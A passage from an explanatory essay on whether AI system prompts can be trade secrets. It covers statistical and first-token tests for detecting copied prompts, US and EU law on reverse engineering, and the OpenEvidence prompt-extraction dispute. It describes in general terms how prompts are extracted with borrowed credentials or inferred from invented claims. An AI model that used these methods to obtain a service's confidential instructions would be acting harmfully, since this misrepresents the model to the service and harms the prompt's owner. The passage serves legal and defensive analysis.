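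An owner who suspects that somebody has taken a prompt can test for it without seeing the other service's instructions. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. The insurer would put the same questions to the suspect service and to its own prompt running on the same model, turn each answer into an embedding, and measure the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets.

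The software then repeatedly shuffles all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and measures the distance between those sets. If both services use the same prompt, the original sets should be about as far apart as the random ones. If the original sets are further apart than almost all the random ones, the prompts probably differ.

Suppose the insurer collects five answers from each service. There are 126 ways to divide the ten answers into two sets of five. If the prompts were the same, the real division would have a 1 in 126 chance (0.8%) of having the greatest distance. If it does have the greatest distance, the insurer could reasonably conclude that the prompts differ.

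If the owner sets the usual cut-off of 5%, the test will wrongly clear about one in 20 services that do use the insurer's prompt. The test may also fail to distinguish two prompts that are different. The cut-off doesn't fix the rate of this second error, but the error becomes rarer as the owner collects more answers.

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* reports that even small changes to a prompt produce a detectable difference in the answers. This protects innocent competitors from false accusations, but a thief who rewrites a few lines may go undetected. The theft could also be missed if the insurer guesses the wrong model, because the answers would then differ even if the prompts were identical.

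*PromPrint* (2026) describes the other approach, first-token fingerprinting. It uses the first token of a reply, which depends on the system prompt as well as the question. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers a report of a burst pipe with a reply starting with "First" in 70% of runs, while other assistants on the same model do so in 40%. The insurer sends the report to the suspect service 50 times and calls it a match if at least 28 replies start with "First". This test would miss a true copy about 1.2% of the time and wrongly flag an unrelated service about 1.6% of the time. If the other assistants started with "First" in 65% of runs, 50 replies would be far too few to tell them apart.

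These calculations assume that the suspect's software passes on the model's reply unchanged. A service that put a standard greeting before every answer would hide the first token completely.

A match on either test shows only that two services behave alike, so the owner would still have to show how the other side got the prompt. A copy made by behavioural inference would probably not match, because its prompt would be worded differently.

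### What makes something a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act sets two main conditions for a trade secret, which Pathway Medical quotes from section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Article 2 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive (2016) sets similar conditions, with the wording "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Britain adopted the EU definition in regulations in 2018.

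The insurer's procedure for doubtful claims could well qualify. Whether the £2,400 limit qualifies is less certain, because six well-chosen claims might reveal it. A court would have to decide whether that makes the limit readily ascertainable, and whether anyone could make those six claims honestly.

Reasonable measures need not be perfect. OpenEvidence lists confidentiality agreements for all staff, system prompt access for only a handful of employees, encryption, terms of use that forbid extraction, blocked accounts and a model trained to refuse extraction requests. A confidentiality instruction may therefore help in court even if it does little to stop an outsider.

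Owners still have to explain why a prompt counts as secret if their assistant reveals it. Troutman (2025), a law firm's article on the dispute, asks whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. The owner's case looks weak if the assistant recites its prompt to anyone who asks, and stronger if the assistant refuses and someone spends days getting round the refusal. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover their prompts, which may make it harder to argue that relying on a prompt's secrecy was reasonable.

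The owner must also tell the court what the secret is. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" without describing its contents, even under seal, where only the court and the parties could have read them. An insurer would do better to identify particular rules in its prompt. If it claimed the whole prompt as a secret, it would face the same objection, since much of the text would be ordinary instructions to be polite.

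### How the law treats reverse engineering

In the United States, acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret is unlawful only if done wrongfully, which usually involves "improper means". Section 1839 defines these to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage, and excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A company may therefore buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns.

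This is why Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) treats OpenEvidence's claim as particularly interesting. Questioning an assistant to learn how it works resembles taking apart a product, but using someone else's identification number to reach it looks more like misrepresentation. OpenEvidence's strongest argument may therefore have concerned how Pathway gained access rather than what it typed.

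In the insurer example, a plumber who notices over several years that claims up to £2,400 are approved quickly has learned the limit lawfully, but someone who finds it by submitting invented claims has used misrepresentation.

Pathway also argued that the Act does not cover failed attempts. The Act's definition of misappropriation does not, but section 1836 lets a court issue an order to prevent "threatened misappropriation". A company that discovers a rival's attempt may therefore be able to stop it before it succeeds.

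Article 3 of the EU Directive makes it lawful to acquire a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in the person's possession. The person must have no legally valid duty to limit the acquisition. The Directive refers to a "product or object", and it is not obvious whether a chat service that runs on the owner's computers counts as one.

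The amount of information collected may also affect whether collecting it is lawful. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 US appeals court decision. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public insurance website. Each quote was public, but the court held that the whole collection could still be a trade secret and that taking so much of it by bot could be improper.

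*Compulife* is probably the nearest precedent for behavioural inference because the bot requested only the quotes that the site existed to give, though the case did not involve an AI assistant. Daydreaming used about thirty tasks per skill, far fewer than the bot's 43 million queries. A court might also distinguish collecting a database piece by piece from working out a rule, which is closer to ordinary reverse engineering.

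### What terms of service add

Many companies forbid reverse engineering in their terms of service, including the vendors Tsai and colleagues describe. Under the EU Directive, such a ban can make otherwise lawful study unlawful if it creates a valid duty. Recital 16 of the Directive treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and notes that the law can limit such agreements. EU software law, for example, voids contract terms that stop someone from observing how a program works, but this protects people who have the right to use a copy of the program. A customer who only chats with the insurer's assistant may not have that right.

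American law is less settled. Beck Reed Riden, the law firm that published the article on distillation, says it is an open question whether reverse engineering becomes improper means when it breaks a service's terms.

The owner can also sue for breach of contract if the customer agreed to the terms. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms were unenforceable because unregistered visitors never had to accept them. That argument seems weak for someone who had registered, though it would depend on what the registration page required. Under Massachusetts law the owner must also prove that the breach caused harm, which is difficult if the assistant revealed nothing.

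A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer works out the settlement limit in breach of the insurer's terms and a newspaper prints it, the insurer may have a claim against the customer but usually has no contract with the newspaper's readers. Trade-secret law also covers people who use a secret knowing that somebody else obtained it improperly.

Owners have also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Pathway cites an appeals court's ruling that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", does not violate the Act. The judge let OpenEvidence's claim against Doximity proceed, which suggests that also using false credentials could violate it, but the parties settled before any final decision.

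### Protecting expertise and checking decisions

OpenEvidence argued that companies will have less reason to do years of testing if anyone can take the results by tricking a chatbot. This argument is strongest for specialised agents, whose instructions may be most of what the vendor has to sell. A vendor that spends a year refining a procedure could lose its advantage to a competitor that copies it cheaply.

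But even OpenEvidence accepted that competitors may study ordinary outputs. Its complaint calls testing a rival's product "a widely accepted practice" and compares it to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. OpenEvidence objected to the attempt to obtain the recipe. Behavioural inference falls between the two because it uses only ordinary outputs to work out confidential processes.

Researchers and customers who want to test an insurer's assistant for bias may have to submit matched claims under invented names, which the insurer's terms would probably forbid. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with false profiles would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. The websites could still have sued them for breach of contract. Pathway also cites a 2024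 finding by the US Copyright Office that the ban on bypassing copyright protections does not prevent research that uses adversarial prompts.

The EU Directive has exceptions for people who acquire or disclose a trade secret to exercise freedom of expression, as journalists do, or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but neither exception would help a competitor.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, so customers in the EU may not need to probe the assistant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to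 the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The right might not help a customer whose claim the insurer's assistant refers to staff, because a person then decides. It would be more useful to a customer whose claim the assistant rejects by itself.
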